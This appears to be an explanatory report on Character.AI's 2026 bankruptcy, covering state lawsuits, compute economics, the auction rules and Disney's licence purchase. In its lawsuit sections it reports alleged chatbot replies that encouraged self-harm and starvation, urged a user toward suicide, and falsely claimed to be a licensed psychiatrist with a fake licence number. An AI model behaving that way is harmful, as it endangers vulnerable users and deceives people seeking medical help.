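| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Information from seven companies | Outcome unclear |
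| Investigation by several states, after the 2024 Garcia suit | State consumer protection and privacy laws | Agreed terms on safety and privacy | Talks had failed |
| Kentucky's suit, 8 January 2026 | Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act and other laws | Permanent court order, civil penalties and surrender of profits | Undecided |
| Pennsylvania's suit, 1 May 2026 | Medical Practice Act | Court order against chatbots posing as doctors | No final decision known |

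The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, sent questions to Character Technologies, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and others. It asked how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer, but the inquiry carries no penalty for what their products have done.

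Senate Democrats also looked into the safety of companion apps, and in September 2025 Garcia (2025) testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. She objected, among other things, to the chatbots' memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are AI. Their makers must also have a procedure for directing minors who talk about suicide to crisis services, and must report to the state on how they use it.

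### Kentucky's suit and its figures on minors

Russell Coleman of Kentucky was the first state attorney general to sue the company. He also sued Shazeer and De Freitas personally, but not Google. The state says the company marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment while the app encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed minors to sexual content. It also says some characters came from shows for small children, such as *Bluey* and *Paw Patrol*, and mentions Disney's 2025 demand that the company remove Disney characters.

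Much of the complaint is about what the founders knew. They had worked on LaMDA and co-written a February 2022 paper that set safety goals for it and described work still to be done. Kentucky alleges that they released Character.AI that September without completing this work. The complaint quotes Shazeer saying in a 2023 interview that large companies worry about products that "can say anything", that a start-up could move faster, and that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can". These remarks show that the founders were in a hurry and knew that a chatbot could embarrass its maker. They are weaker evidence that the founders expected children to be hurt. But Kentucky alleges that the founders "knew or should have known" of the danger, and it is much easier to prove that they should have known than that they knew.

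The complaint also contains the best available figures on minors. Company records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, and the owners of more than 2.1 million of them, about one in ten, had given an age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The true share is probably higher, because children who lied about their age count as adults. These figures count accounts, not active users. Coleman says Kentucky has tens of thousands of active users, thousands of them under 18, as WKMS (2026) reported.

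In early October 2026, days before the bankruptcy, Kentucky made public some passages that had been blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that they describe chats from 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user worried about their weight and recommended starving. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The passages also include a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had mocked them and urged them to kill themselves.

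The dates matter because these chats took place after Garcia's suit had made the danger widely known. The email is especially awkward for the company because it suggests that somebody told it directly about such a reply. But the passages omit the circumstances of the chats and the users' ages, although Kentucky says some were children. A few examples also do not show how common such replies were among millions of conversations. Oberoi tried to get similar replies from the app and could not, but this evidence is about as limited, because one reporter's test covers very few characters.

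The company responded to the January complaint by saying it would "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety". Kentucky's case was still undecided when the company filed for bankruptcy.

### Pennsylvania and the chatbot that claimed to be a doctor

Pennsylvania's case is much narrower. An investigator from the state's professional licensing agency opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including one described as a "doctor of psychiatry", according to the Associated Press (2026). When the investigator asked about medication, the character allegedly replied that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". It said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London and was licensed in Pennsylvania, and it gave a false licence number, NPR (2026) reported.

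Pennsylvania's medical board and the department that oversees it filed suit in the Commonwealth Court. The state's Medical Practice Act forbids any person or entity without a licence from posing as a licensed doctor. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is undecided (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*). It is unclear whether the court had ruled on that request by 12 October.

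This approach avoids several of the problems in Garcia's case. The state has a record of its own investigator's conversation and does not have to prove that a patient was harmed. It is harder to establish who posed as a licence holder. A user may have written the character's description, the language model produced the false licence number, and Character Technologies ran the service. The company has long displayed notices that characters are not real people and that what they write should be treated as fiction. A court would have to decide whether such a notice is enough when the character claims to hold a licence.

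Goldman had similarly objected in Garcia's case that the therapist characters sounded more like gameplay than an advertisement for licensed services. That may be true for a user who wants to act out a scene, but it is less convincing for someone who searches for psychiatry because they feel ill.

### Failed talks with the states

Several other states, including Illinois, had been investigating the company since Garcia's suit. They believed they had found possible breaches of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their concerns, which Bot Mutiny lists, ranged from chatbots posing as licensed professionals to misleading statements about the app's safety, and largely overlapped with Kentucky's and Pennsylvania's. No court had tested the investigators' conclusions.

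Bot Mutiny reports that the states tried to negotiate terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed. The details of the talks are not public, but the states' later demands probably give some idea of what they wanted. Those demands include age checks that rely on more than a birthdate, the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and limits on using chats to train AI models.

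The limit on under-18 chat remained the company's own policy, without an agreement that might have made it legally binding. The states warned that the limit was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser".

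## Revenue, compute costs and the causes of the failure

The company attributes its failure only partly to lawsuits and regulators. In a sworn declaration signed on 13 October 2026, the day after the filing, chief executive Colin Adams described a business whose costs had always exceeded its income. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 26-page declaration and its 42-page exhibit in detail.

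Adams is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, which the company wants to hire as its financial adviser. He wrote the declaration to support the company's requests to the court, and he was too new to the job to have witnessed most of what he describes. His figures deserve more trust than his explanations, because he gave them under oath and creditors can check them against the accounts.

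### The declared figures

The table shows revenue for single months and average monthly spending on computing and salaries. Most of the figures come from the declaration. The 2025 subscription figure is an estimate. PYMNTS reported annualized revenue of about $30 million for July 2025, or $2.5 million a month, and Adams attributes $0.5 million of that to advertising. The user numbers for 2024 and 2025 come from the earlier press reports.

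| Per month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $0.6m (January) | about $2m (July) | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising | none | $0.5m (July) | $2.5m (August) |
| Computing | $13.8m | $10m | $7.0m (January to August) |
| Salaries and benefits | not public | not public | $2.5m (January to August) |
| Legal costs | not public | not public | not public |
| Operating loss | not public | not public | $8–9m (August) |
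| Active users | perhaps 28m (peak) | 20m (February) | 12m |

Subscriptions and advertising add up to $5.3 million for August 2026, which is also the company's highest monthly revenue. The sum fits Rijo's account, which puts the peaks for subscriptions and total revenue both in August, though the Polish technology magazine iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) places them in different periods. That total leaves almost nothing for the in-app purchases introduced in early 2026, unless the company counts them as subscriptions.

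Full-year revenue is not public, but it can be roughly estimated for 2024. Subscriptions brought in $0.6 million that January. In December the company had about 139,000 paying subscribers, according to Rijo, who at $9.99 each would have paid about $1.4 million that month. If revenue rose steadily in between, it came to about $12 million for the year, while computing cost about fourteen times as much.

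In July 2025, Character Technologies spent four times its revenue on computing. By August 2026, its computing costs exceeded revenue by about a third. The company was still losing a great deal of money, but its finances had improved quickly, and it described the August loss as an improvement.

Adams also gave the figure of 12 million users that the states later cited. He wrote in the declaration that the app had "approximately 12 million active monthly users", who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Elsewhere he mentioned "tens of millions of users", which probably includes people who had stopped using the app. If the 12 million figure is right, the company had lost 40% of its monthly users since February 2025 while more than doubling its revenue, and monthly revenue per user had risen from roughly 12 cents to 44 cents.

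### Why long conversations cost money

A chatbot's owner pays for the computation behind every reply, whereas an extra hour of use costs the owner of a photo app almost nothing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token, specialised chips have to run a calculation with the model's billions of weights. The industry calls this work inference.

Long conversations add to the cost because the model needs the earlier messages as well as the latest one. A chat of 100 exchanges, each adding 100 words, ends up 10,000 words long. But a model that processes the whole history before each reply would process 100 words for the first reply, 200 for the second and 10,000 for the last, or 505,000 in total. A chat twice as long would require about four times as much processing.

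Developers avoid most of this repetition by caching, or storing, the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so that only the new message needs full processing. But the stored results take up expensive memory on the chips, and the model still has to use them for every token it writes. Developers can also drop the oldest messages, which saves money but makes the character forget them.

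Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that Character.AI processed more than 1 billion queries a day, according to the company and its infrastructure partners. At a computing cost of $7 million a month, a dollar would pay for more than 4,000 queries. Some of these may have been background jobs, such as safety checks, so a dollar may have bought fewer replies.

Most users did not pay for Character.AI. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* contrasts the app with Replika, a companion chatbot that asks for a subscription up front. Replika earns more from each user, but fewer people start using it. Character.AI let anyone chat for free and tried to turn its heaviest users into subscribers. Someone could therefore chat for hours every day, cost the company far more than the average user and never subscribe. Advertising reduced this problem somewhat, since free users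 who stay longer also see more ads.

### What an average user earned and cost

The declared figures are enough to work out roughly what an average user earned and cost in August 2026, and how many users would have had to subscribe for the company to break even. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The company had 12 million monthly users in August, and computing cost $7.0 million, the average for the year to date.
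- Total costs were $13.8 million, which is the month's revenue of $5.3 million plus $8.5 million, the midpoint of the declared loss.
- A subscriber paid $9.99 a month, the price in 2025, and the company kept $8.50 after fees to app stores and payment firms. Its revenue figures already leave out those fees.
- Advertising revenue would stay at $2.5 million, and new subscribers would not use the app more than before.

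On these assumptions, an average user brought in 44 cents a month but cost the company 58 cents in computing and $1.15 in total. About 330,000 users, or 2.7%, were subscribers. The company would have needed 4.4% of users to subscribe to cover its computing costs, and about 11%, or 1.3 million people, to cover all its costs.

The fees are a guess. If the company kept the full $9.99, the three shares would be 2.3%, 3.8% and 9.4%. In either case, it needed about four times as many subscribers as it had. Commonly, only a few percent of users pay for an app that has a free version, so covering the computing bill looks achievable, but the company would have needed unusual success to cover all its costs.

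The app cost little to run per hour of use. If all 12 million users had spent two hours a day on it, computing would have cost about one cent an hour. The two-hour figure is an average that probably covers only the days on which people opened the app, so the true cost was higher, but it may still have been only a few cents. The company was in difficulty because its revenue per hour of use was even lower.

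### Cheaper computing, ads and unhappy users

Adams says the company cut its losses by reducing its staff and by moving to open-weight models and cheaper chips. Sacra reports that in January 2026 the company also doubled the amount of text its chips could process and halved the cost per token.

The computing bill fell by only 30% from 2025 to 2026, even though the app seems to have been losing users. The improvement may have covered only part of the service, or the remaining users may have generated more text each. The company may also have been contractually required to keep paying for rented chips it no longer needed.

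The company launched in-app advertising in mid-2025. Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, also introduced a social video feed and signed up brands such as Yelp and Webtoon, according to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. In March 2026 the company agreed new terms with a large online advertising provider. Monthly advertising revenue grew fivefold in thirteen months.

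Subscriptions grew more slowly. Adams attributes their growth since 2024 to "increased marketing and other efforts", so the company paid for at least some of it. Its marketing spending is not public, so it is unclear whether the new subscribers were worth the cost of attracting them. The company released new models about two weeks before it filed for bankruptcy, too late to make much difference to its finances.

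iMagazine reports that some users complained about usage limits, ads and worse conversations. According to RoboRhythms, a blog and a weak source, users had asked for better memory, longer replies and characters who stayed in character, but got stickers, image generation and a discovery feed. Better memory and longer replies are among the most expensive things a chatbot company can provide. Giving users more of what they wanted from the chats would have required the company to spend more on computing when it was trying to spend less.

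Koebler, who writes for the news site 404 Media, calls the result "enshittification", a popular term for making a product worse to make more money from it. The complaints are real, but they don't show how many people left because of the changes. User numbers fell, but over the same period the company also barred minors from its main feature and received a lot of bad publicity. Subscription revenue from the remaining users reached a record, which would be surprising if the product had become bad enough to drive most paying users away.

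### Which causes mattered most

The company has not said how much each of its stated causes contributed to the failure, but some of them can be tested against the declared figures.

#### Costs and legal bills

Character Technologies spent $75.8 million on computing and pay from January to August 2026. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, or $42.4 million over those eight months. It therefore lost at least $33 million, more than $4 million a month, before legal costs. This supports the company's statement that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

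Legal bills could still have added considerably to the loss. Computing made up 45% of costs, according to Rijo. If that share applies to August, computing cost about $6.2 million that month. Subtracting that and $2.5 million for salaries leaves about $5 million for everything else, including marketing, insurance, outside contractors and lawyers. Ordinary legal bills would be part of that $5 million, unless the company excluded some of them from its operating loss.

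Koebler describes the company's legal costs as "enormous", but there are no published figures to check this against. Insurers paid part of these costs. Rijo found in another of the company's court papers that its main bank account received money from insurers "for certain legal settlements". The amounts are not public.

Apart from its legal bills, the company faced potential liability. Other families and more states could still sue, and a jury could have awarded damages far larger than the company's monthly costs. No accountant could have said in advance how likely such an award was.

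#### The loss of minors

The app's monthly users fell from about 20 million in February 2025 to about 12 million by the bankruptcy. One in ten US accounts belonged to someone who had admitted to being under 18. If that share applied to all users, about 2 million of the 20 million were minors, and losing all of them would explain a quarter of the drop. The true share of minors was probably higher, and some adults may have left because they didn't want to prove their age. But Rijo points out that the declaration does not specify whether the 12 million figure dates from before or after the company removed minors from open-ended chat, so this estimate is uncertain.

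Whatever the number, the direct effect on revenue was probably small. Teenagers are less likely than adults to have a bank card, and the company earned little from ads when it began restricting minors in October 2025. Both subscription and advertising revenue reached their highest known levels the following August. Minors had also used computing power, so their departure saved money. The restriction hurt the company's prospects more, because advertisers might have paid to reach these users and some of them would have become paying adults.

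#### Money from investors

Adams told the court that the lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. The company's investment banker gave a similar reason for buyers' lack of interest, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). Both had an interest in saying so, because it suggests that the company looked properly for money and failed for reasons beyond its control.

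The explanation is still plausible, because new investors in a company with pending lawsuits risk losing their money to the plaintiffs. They can account for a known legal bill by paying less for their shares, but an unknown number of future claims over the deaths of children is much harder to price.

Between July 2025 and August 2026, monthly revenue rose by about $2.8 million and the computing bill fell by about $3 million. If the company had kept improving at that rate and its other costs had stayed the same, it would have broken even about nineteen months later, after losing about another $80 million, which was more than it had left.

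This projection is optimistic, because the company had already made the easiest savings, its audience was shrinking, and ad revenue rarely keeps growing fivefold. But even twice that sum would have been within the few hundred million dollars that its executives had discussed raising in 2025. PYMNTS calculated at the time that a $1 billion valuation would be 33 times the company's recent revenue, roughly in line with other AI apps. Investors were paying similar multiples for comparable companies, so the losses alone do not explain why Character Technologies could not raise the money.

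The lawsuits could have put investors off, but so could the fact that the company had lost its founders and stopped building its own models. The public record does not show which mattered more to the investors who turned it down. The lawsuits probably mattered more in 2026, because the founders had already been gone for a year by the time of the 2025 talks.

#### Competition

Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can afford to lose money on character chat because it keeps people using their other products. Character Technologies had no other products. Users could have switched to a cheaper or free service if it had raised its price, and they could do the same when it limited free use.

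Smaller rivals may have hurt it more. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier. Character.AI's subscriptions brought in at most $8.4 million that quarter, less than 6% of that total. The comparison is imprecise, since the $150 million may include app stores' fees and leave out subscriptions bought on the web. Still, most of the money people spent on companion apps went to Character.AI's competitors, although it was one of the best-known apps of this kind.

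Low revenue per user looks like the underlying cause of the failure. It made the company dependent on outside money, which the lawsuits and the founders' departure made very hard to get. Legal bills and the loss of underage users seem to have mattered less, although a full breakdown of costs could show that the legal bills mattered more.

### Do "the economics of AI" not work?

Koebler draws a much broader conclusion in his headline, that the bankruptcy documents "show the economics of AI don't work". He calls the case one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, he argues that many AI companies have similar costs, and that the large ones survive by continually raising new money or, like Google and Meta, by paying for AI with advertising revenue.

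The declaration partly supports this. Character Technologies had millions of devoted users but did not earn enough to pay for the computing they used, even after it gave up its own models, cut its staff and filled the app with ads. Investors had also paid for much of what those users received. If other chatbot companies charge less than their replies cost and depend on new investment, they could fail in the same way when that investment stops.

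But the filing also shows that the monthly computing bill halved between 2024 and 2026, while revenue rose several times over. An app that cannot cover its computing costs at 2024 prices may be able to at 2027 prices. Most of the August loss came from costs other than computing. Revenue fell short of the average computing bill by about $1.7 million, and the remaining loss of roughly $7 million came from pay, marketing, lawyers and other expenses that any app company might have.

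According to Sacra, Chai, a rival app that lets users talk to characters, reached about $40 million in annual revenue with more than 10 million users, partly by using its own smaller models, which cost less to run. That is about 33 cents per user a month, less than Character.AI earned in August. If Chai is in better shape, its costs must be the reason. Replika earns more per user from a much smaller audience.

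These examples show that people will pay for companion chatbots, but not that the business is profitable. A company with revenue of $150 million a quarter could still lose money, and neither Chai's nor Replika's profits are public. The revenue figures are therefore weaker evidence against Koebler's claim than they seem.

His claim also covers far more than companion apps. iMagazine notes that one bankruptcy does not prove that a bubble is bursting, and that companies selling AI software to businesses have customers who pay on different terms. A firm may gladly pay many times $9.99 for software that saves an employee several hours a week, while someone who chats with a fictional character for fun has many free alternatives. The declaration is good evidence about a free entertainment app with very heavy use and few subscribers, but it is little evidence about the rest of the industry.

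A new owner could run the app without taking on the old company's staff or, if the court agrees, its lawsuits. At August's revenue, it would still have to cut computing costs to about a quarter below the year's average before it had any money to pay employees.

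## The search for a buyer and the rules of the auction

Character Technologies spent more than a year looking for a buyer or investor before it filed for bankruptcy. Nearly all public information about the search comes from Adam Dunayer, one of the company's investment bankers, who described it in a declaration on 13 October 2026. Rijo says Dunayer works at Houlihan Capital, but the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* lists a different firm, Houlihan Lokey, as its banker.

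### Twenty-eight approaches and one offer

In August 2025 the company hired another investment bank, which Dunayer calls only the "Prior Banker", to seek both a buyer and new funding. The bank approached about 28 parties. Most were investment firms or companies that might combine Character.AI with one of their own businesses. Dunayer wrote that they admired the product and its devoted users, but that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great".

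Only one of the 28 made a proposal, and the company decided that it was not "actionable". Bankers use the word for an offer that could realistically lead to a completed deal. An offer can fail that test if, for example, the bidder lacks the money or sets conditions the seller cannot meet. It is unclear why this one failed.

Dunayer's account of the buyers' reasons is second-hand, because the company hired his firm in September 2026, after the earlier bank had left. He was also trying to persuade Judge Brendan Shannon that a short auction would be enough, and the long, failed search helped his case. Buyers who decline may also prefer citing lawsuits to telling a seller that its business is not worth much.

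The auction gives some evidence that the lawsuits had put buyers off. In bankruptcy, buyers could hope to take the app free of most old claims, and at least two companies (Smirks and Pangs, and the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings) bid for it even though most of the staff had left. But the price was also much lower. In 2025 the company's executives had discussed a valuation of more than $1 billion, while the winning bid for the app was a little over $32 million. Some of the 28 might have been interested at that price, even with the lawsuits.

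By September 2026 the company was negotiating with Disney and one other party. A committee of independent directors compared their proposals. Its criteria included how likely each deal was to close and whether the company could still run the app safely afterwards.

Disney signed a confidentiality agreement on 19 August, and Character Technologies signed an "Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement" with Disney on 18 September, according to *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026). An exclusivity agreement usually bars the seller from negotiating with anyone else for a time. If this one did, the new bankers had less than three weeks to find other buyers before it was signed.

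### Why a buyer might prefer a bankruptcy sale

According to a report in Wired magazine, summarised in *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026), Disney asked the company to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could buy what it wanted without the lawsuits. The timing makes this plausible. Disney paid $7.5 million of its $20 million price before the filing, and its purchase agreement is dated the day after, so it must have known that a bankruptcy was coming.

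Outside bankruptcy, a company that buys all of a start-up's shares also gets its debts and lawsuits. A company that buys only selected assets avoids most of them, unless it in effect carries on the old business. Taking a non-exclusive licence would hardly count as carrying on the business by itself, but Disney was also hiring most of the staff.

Buying from a failing company outside bankruptcy is also risky because, if the seller later goes bankrupt, its estate can sue to recover property that was sold too cheaply. Character Technologies' estate might now challenge payments from the 2024 Google deal in much the same way. A public auction and a judge's approval make it much harder to argue that the price was too low. Bankruptcy law also protects buyers who act in good faith. Unless a court puts the sale on hold, a successful appeal generally cannot take the property away from them.

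In return, buyers have to accept a public process in which a rival can outbid them. They also give up some of the usual ways to back out, since bidders must be able to make offers that do not depend on further investigation of the business or on finding the money, according to *Top 10 Questions About Bankruptcy Sales* (2024), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. A bidder for Character.AI therefore had to examine the app, its AI models and its legal problems before making an offer.

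### Money, creditors and staff on the filing date

The company had about $59.4 million in the bank on 12 October, probably including Disney's advance payment. Law360 puts its debts at more than $50 million, and the range on the petition form goes up to $100 million. The cash would have paid off debts at the bottom of that range but only about 60% of debts at the top. Bot Mutiny reported on 14 October that the company had not yet filed the detailed schedules that would narrow the range.

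The petition lists Kentucky and Pennsylvania among the 20 largest unsecured creditors because of their lawsuits. Neither state had won a judgment, so their place on the list does not mean the company owed them a known sum. Colorado also entered the case on 13 October, without explaining its interest.

The company seems to have had no large secured loan. A secured lender's lawyers would normally receive copies of any objections to a sale, but the court-approved notice lists only the company's lawyers and bankers, Disney's lawyers, the US Trustee and any creditors' committee. Without such a lender, more of the sale money would go to unsecured creditors.

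The company had 86 full-time employees at the end of September, 66 of whom accepted jobs at Disney. On 13 October, 18 were still on the payroll, including six on the safety team. The company expected only eight to stay until the end of the case.

In the first days, the company mostly asked for permission to keep operating. Besides its requests about wages and bank accounts, it filed a motion on utility services and asked to appoint Stretto, a firm that sends notices and tracks creditors' claims. It also wanted to leave behind any furniture in its New York office, which it rented from WeWork.

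The company also asked for more time to comply with section 345(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, which generally requires a debtor's bank deposits to be insured or backed by collateral. Federal insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, a tiny part of the company's cash. The company collected most of its income through two accounts at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 and is now part of First Citizens.

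### Why file with $59.4 million in the bank?

At the August rate of loss, the company's $59.4 million would have lasted about seven months, or six without Disney's advance. After its earlier search, the company had little reason to expect new money by then. If it had kept operating until its cash ran out, its creditors could have recovered only what a buyer would pay for an app with no staff and no cash.

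A Chapter 11 case costs a lot in fees, and the app has to keep running until a buyer takes over. Character Technologies could pay for its own case, but companies that file with no cash usually have to borrow, and the lender can then dictate many of the terms of the sale.

Character Technologies could have closed outside bankruptcy by paying its debts and dividing anything left among its shareholders. But its directors would have had to guess how much to set aside for undecided lawsuits and claims not yet brought, and the company would have had no automatic stay or free-and-clear sale. The company told the court that it had filed "to engage in value-maximizing transactions". A sale was therefore the purpose of the bankruptcy from the start, and the company's cash gave it a few months to carry one out.

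### The bidding rules

The company asked the court on 13 October to approve its rules for the auction. A coalition of states and the US Trustee objected. At a hearing on 30 October, Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections if the company made certain changes, according to Rijo (2026), *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. He approved the rules on 4 November.

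The revised version moved the auction from 23 November to 1 December and the sale hearing from 24 November to 3 and 4 December. It also dropped a paragraph that would have treated creditors who did not object as consenting to the sale. Consent is one of the conditions that allow a free-and-clear sale, so under that paragraph people could have lost their rights by missing a notice.

#### The Disney licence

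The rules split the sale into two tracks, one for the Disney licence and one for everything else. Disney was the stalking horse for the licence and would receive a break-up fee of $700,000, or 3.5% of its price, if it lost to a rival. A rival had to offer at least $21.7 million, which covered Disney's price and fee plus an improvement of $1 million.

The states argued that this minimum was too high because the company could keep $5.5 million of Disney's advance payment even if Disney lost the auction. With a rival bid of $16 million, the estate would have had $20.8 million after adding the $5.5 million and subtracting the $700,000 fee. This is more than Disney's $20 million, but the rules excluded such a bid. By the same arithmetic, any offer above $15.2 million would have left the estate better off.

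The states' arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that a bidder in that range existed. Disney won at its opening price, so no rival pushed the price up. The minimum may have kept other bidders away, or nobody else may have wanted a licence to technology whose developers were already moving to Disney.

#### Everything else

The other track covered the platform assets, meaning the app, the brand, the AI models and the user accounts. It had no first bidder when the court approved the rules. The company had until 14 November to name one, and it named Smirks and Pangs that day. The choice would stand without a hearing if nobody objected by the evening of 18 November.

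On 5 November it also published a 48-page model contract for buyers on this track. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract, which left the price, the deposit and the list of assets blank. The buyer would take everything "as is", with almost no right to complain after the closing.

Contracts of this kind usually let a buyer withdraw if the business suffers a "material adverse effect", a serious change for the worse. The model contract excluded investigations and objections by attorneys general from that definition, so a buyer could not use them to withdraw under this clause. According to the banker, fear of regulators had already driven earlier buyers away. The exclusion made a signed deal more secure for the creditors but probably made the app less attractive to cautious companies.

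### The argument over speed

Bids on both tracks were due at noon on 24 November, six weeks after the sale motion and 19 days after the model contract appeared. The company's main argument for a short auction was that its bankers had already tested the market for a year. Its agreement with Disney also bound it to an outside closing date of 17 December, after which a party can normally walk away. The company now expects to close around 31 December, so Disney has presumably agreed to wait.

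Delay also cost about $2 million a week, based on August's losses. The company no longer had to pay most of its staff, but it now had bankruptcy costs. Users and the few people still running the app could also leave.

The states said rival bidders needed more time and better access to information. The earlier search did not fully resolve this concern, because the 28 parties had considered a company with its staff and its legal problems. The November bidders were considering an app without most of its staff and, they hoped, without the old claims, so they had to make a new estimate of its value.

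Jones wanted a delay for a different reason. He argued that the court should pause the sale of the data and AI models until it knew how the company had built the models, because the company might have used data it had no right to use. He accepted that the assets could lose value in the meantime. More time would have helped rival bidders only if they could raise their offers by more than the cost of waiting, but Jones questioned whether the company should be allowed to sell these assets at all.

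People who wanted to object had the least time. Their general deadline was 18 November, six days before bids were due and three working days after the company had named Smirks and Pangs. After the auction, they could challenge how the company had conducted it or any changes to a stalking horse's contract. They could also challenge the choice of a winner that was not a stalking horse, but both winners were stalking horses.

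### No known creditors' committee

In many Chapter 11 cases, the US Trustee appoints an official committee of unsecured creditors, usually from those with the largest claims. The committee can investigate the company, negotiate over a sale and oppose it in court, and the bankruptcy estate pays the committee's lawyers. This helps small creditors, who could not afford to fight a sale on their own.

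The company said in its papers of 13 October that no committee existed. The notice approved on 4 November names the lawyers for Disney and the company, but it provides for copies to go to the lawyers of "any official committee" without naming any. There is no public sign that a committee has formed since. The US Trustee may have found too few creditors willing to serve, and the law generally keeps states off these committees, which would rule out Kentucky and Pennsylvania.

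If there was no committee, nobody had the job of bargaining for the unsecured creditors as a group before the auction. The states and the US Trustee challenged the rules, but the US Trustee does not represent creditors, and the states also had other aims, such as protecting users' data, that could lower the price.

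## Disney's licence and its hiring of the staff

In September 2025 Disney sent Character Technologies a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that usually threatens a lawsuit, over the unauthorised use of Disney characters in its app. The company removed the characters, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026). US copyright law often protects a website from damages over material its users upload, if it takes the material down when the owner complains. It is unsettled whether this protection covers lines written by the website's own AI model, so refusing to remove the characters would have been risky. Disney may still have a claim over the earlier use, but it is unclear whether it will pursue one in the bankruptcy.

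Disney was willing to work with AI companies that asked for permission. In December 2025 it announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a three-year licence that would have let users of OpenAI's Sora app make short videos with Disney characters. The deal ended in March 2026, after OpenAI shut Sora down to cut costs.

By August, Disney was in talks with Character Technologies. On 18 September it signed its main agreements with the company and announced that it was hiring Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive. Anand's job at Disney covers AI platforms, data and infrastructure for the whole group. It is unclear what Disney plans to build, but after losing Sora it may prefer to have its own staff and software.

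### What the $20 million buys

Disney is buying certain legal claims and a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to certain intellectual property. A term sheet for the deal lists the technology in more detail. *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package covers nine patents and the code behind the chatbot's training, safety and serving systems. Serving systems are the software that runs a model for many users at once. Character Technologies spent years making this cheaper, so the serving code may be the most useful part for a company with an audience as large as Disney's.

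The licence is perpetual, meaning that it does not expire. It lets Disney use Character Technologies' software, but the announced terms do not allow anyone to restore Disney characters such as Mickey Mouse to the app.

The $20 million does not cover the app, the brand, the finished AI models, the user data or the chats. Disney gets the tools for making a chatbot. It could apply the code to an open-weight model, as Character Technologies did, and train that model on Disney's own scripts and stories. Leaving out the chats also keeps Disney away from the dispute over users' privacy and from millions of user-made characters of the kind it had complained about.

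The legal claims are harder to assess because *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* describes them only as "certain Company claims" and does not identify the people or firms they are against. A bankrupt company's claims can include suits against former executives for mismanagement, suits against former employees for taking trade secrets, and suits to recover payments it made before the bankruptcy. Buyers often purchase claims against people they intend to work with so that nobody else can bring them, and Disney would have the same reason to buy any claims against its new employees. If it is buying claims against outsiders instead, part of the $20 million pays for whatever money those suits might bring in.

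### The agreements of 18 September

The September papers were the term sheet, an exclusivity and prepayment agreement, and a transition services agreement. They settled much of the deal more than three weeks before the bankruptcy and ten weeks before the auction.

The exclusivity agreement restricted the search for other buyers. In its sale motion of 13 October, the company said its bankers needed to start marketing the assets "now that the exclusive period with Disney has concluded". By then, 66 employees had accepted jobs at Disney, so a rival could no longer get both the technology and the team.

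A transition services agreement provides temporary help after a transaction, usually from the seller to the buyer, such as running the buyer's payroll for a few months. Here the people who knew how to run Character.AI were moving to the buyer, Disney, so Disney had to provide the help. *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (Knapp, 2026) reports that former Character Technologies employees now at Disney are to provide the services. The parties revised the agreement on 13 October. The bidding rules also included a form of transition services agreement, presumably so that the buyer of the app could get similar help.

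This arrangement probably made the app easier to sell, since few buyers would want a chatbot that nobody could maintain. But it left Character Technologies dependent on Disney for its daily operations while the company was auctioning a licence that Disney wanted.

Under the prepayment agreement, Disney paid $7.5 million of its price before the filing, leaving $12.5 million due at closing. The advance covered slightly less than one month of the company's losses at the August rate. If a rival won, the company could keep $5.5 million of the advance, and the other $2 million would presumably go back to Disney.

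These terms made the $21.7 million minimum for a rival bid stricter than it looked. A rival paying it would have left the estate with $26.5 million (the bid plus the $5.5 million, minus the break-up fee). That is $6.5 million more than Disney's offer, although the minimum was only $1 million more than Disney's price and break-up fee together.

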